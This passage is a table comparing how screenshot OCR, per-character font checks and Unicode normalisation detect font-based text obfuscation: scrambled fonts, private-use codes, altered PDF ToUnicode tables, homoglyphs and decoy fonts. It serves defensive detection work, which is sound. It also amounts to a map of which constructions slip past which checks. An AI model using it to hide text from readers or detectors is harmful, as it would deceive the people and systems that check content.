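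The table applies when the screenshot shows the page with its own fonts loaded and OCR reads ordinary letters correctly. "Font check" means a check that draws one character at a time.

**Expected effect of each remedy**

| Construction | Reading the screen | Font check | Normalising characters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scrambled source in ordinary letters | Gives the visible text | Detects the wrong letters | No effect |
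| Scrambled source in private codes | Gives the visible text | Detects it if the check includes the private codes; Tritium's does not | No effect |
| Decoy source made with remapped letters | Gives the visible text | Detects the wrong letters | No effect |
| Decoy source made with word substitution on a web page | Gives the visible text | Misses it | No effect |
| PDF with an altered ToUnicode table | Gives the visible text | Detects it only if the check compares the drawing with the extracted text | No effect |
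| Homoglyph text | Gives the visible word but not its code points | Finds nothing wrong, since the font is honest | NFKC leaves Cyrillic letters unchanged; skeletons match the ordinary word |
| Decoy Font | May give the decoy | May raise an alarm although the stored text is correct | No effect, and none needed |
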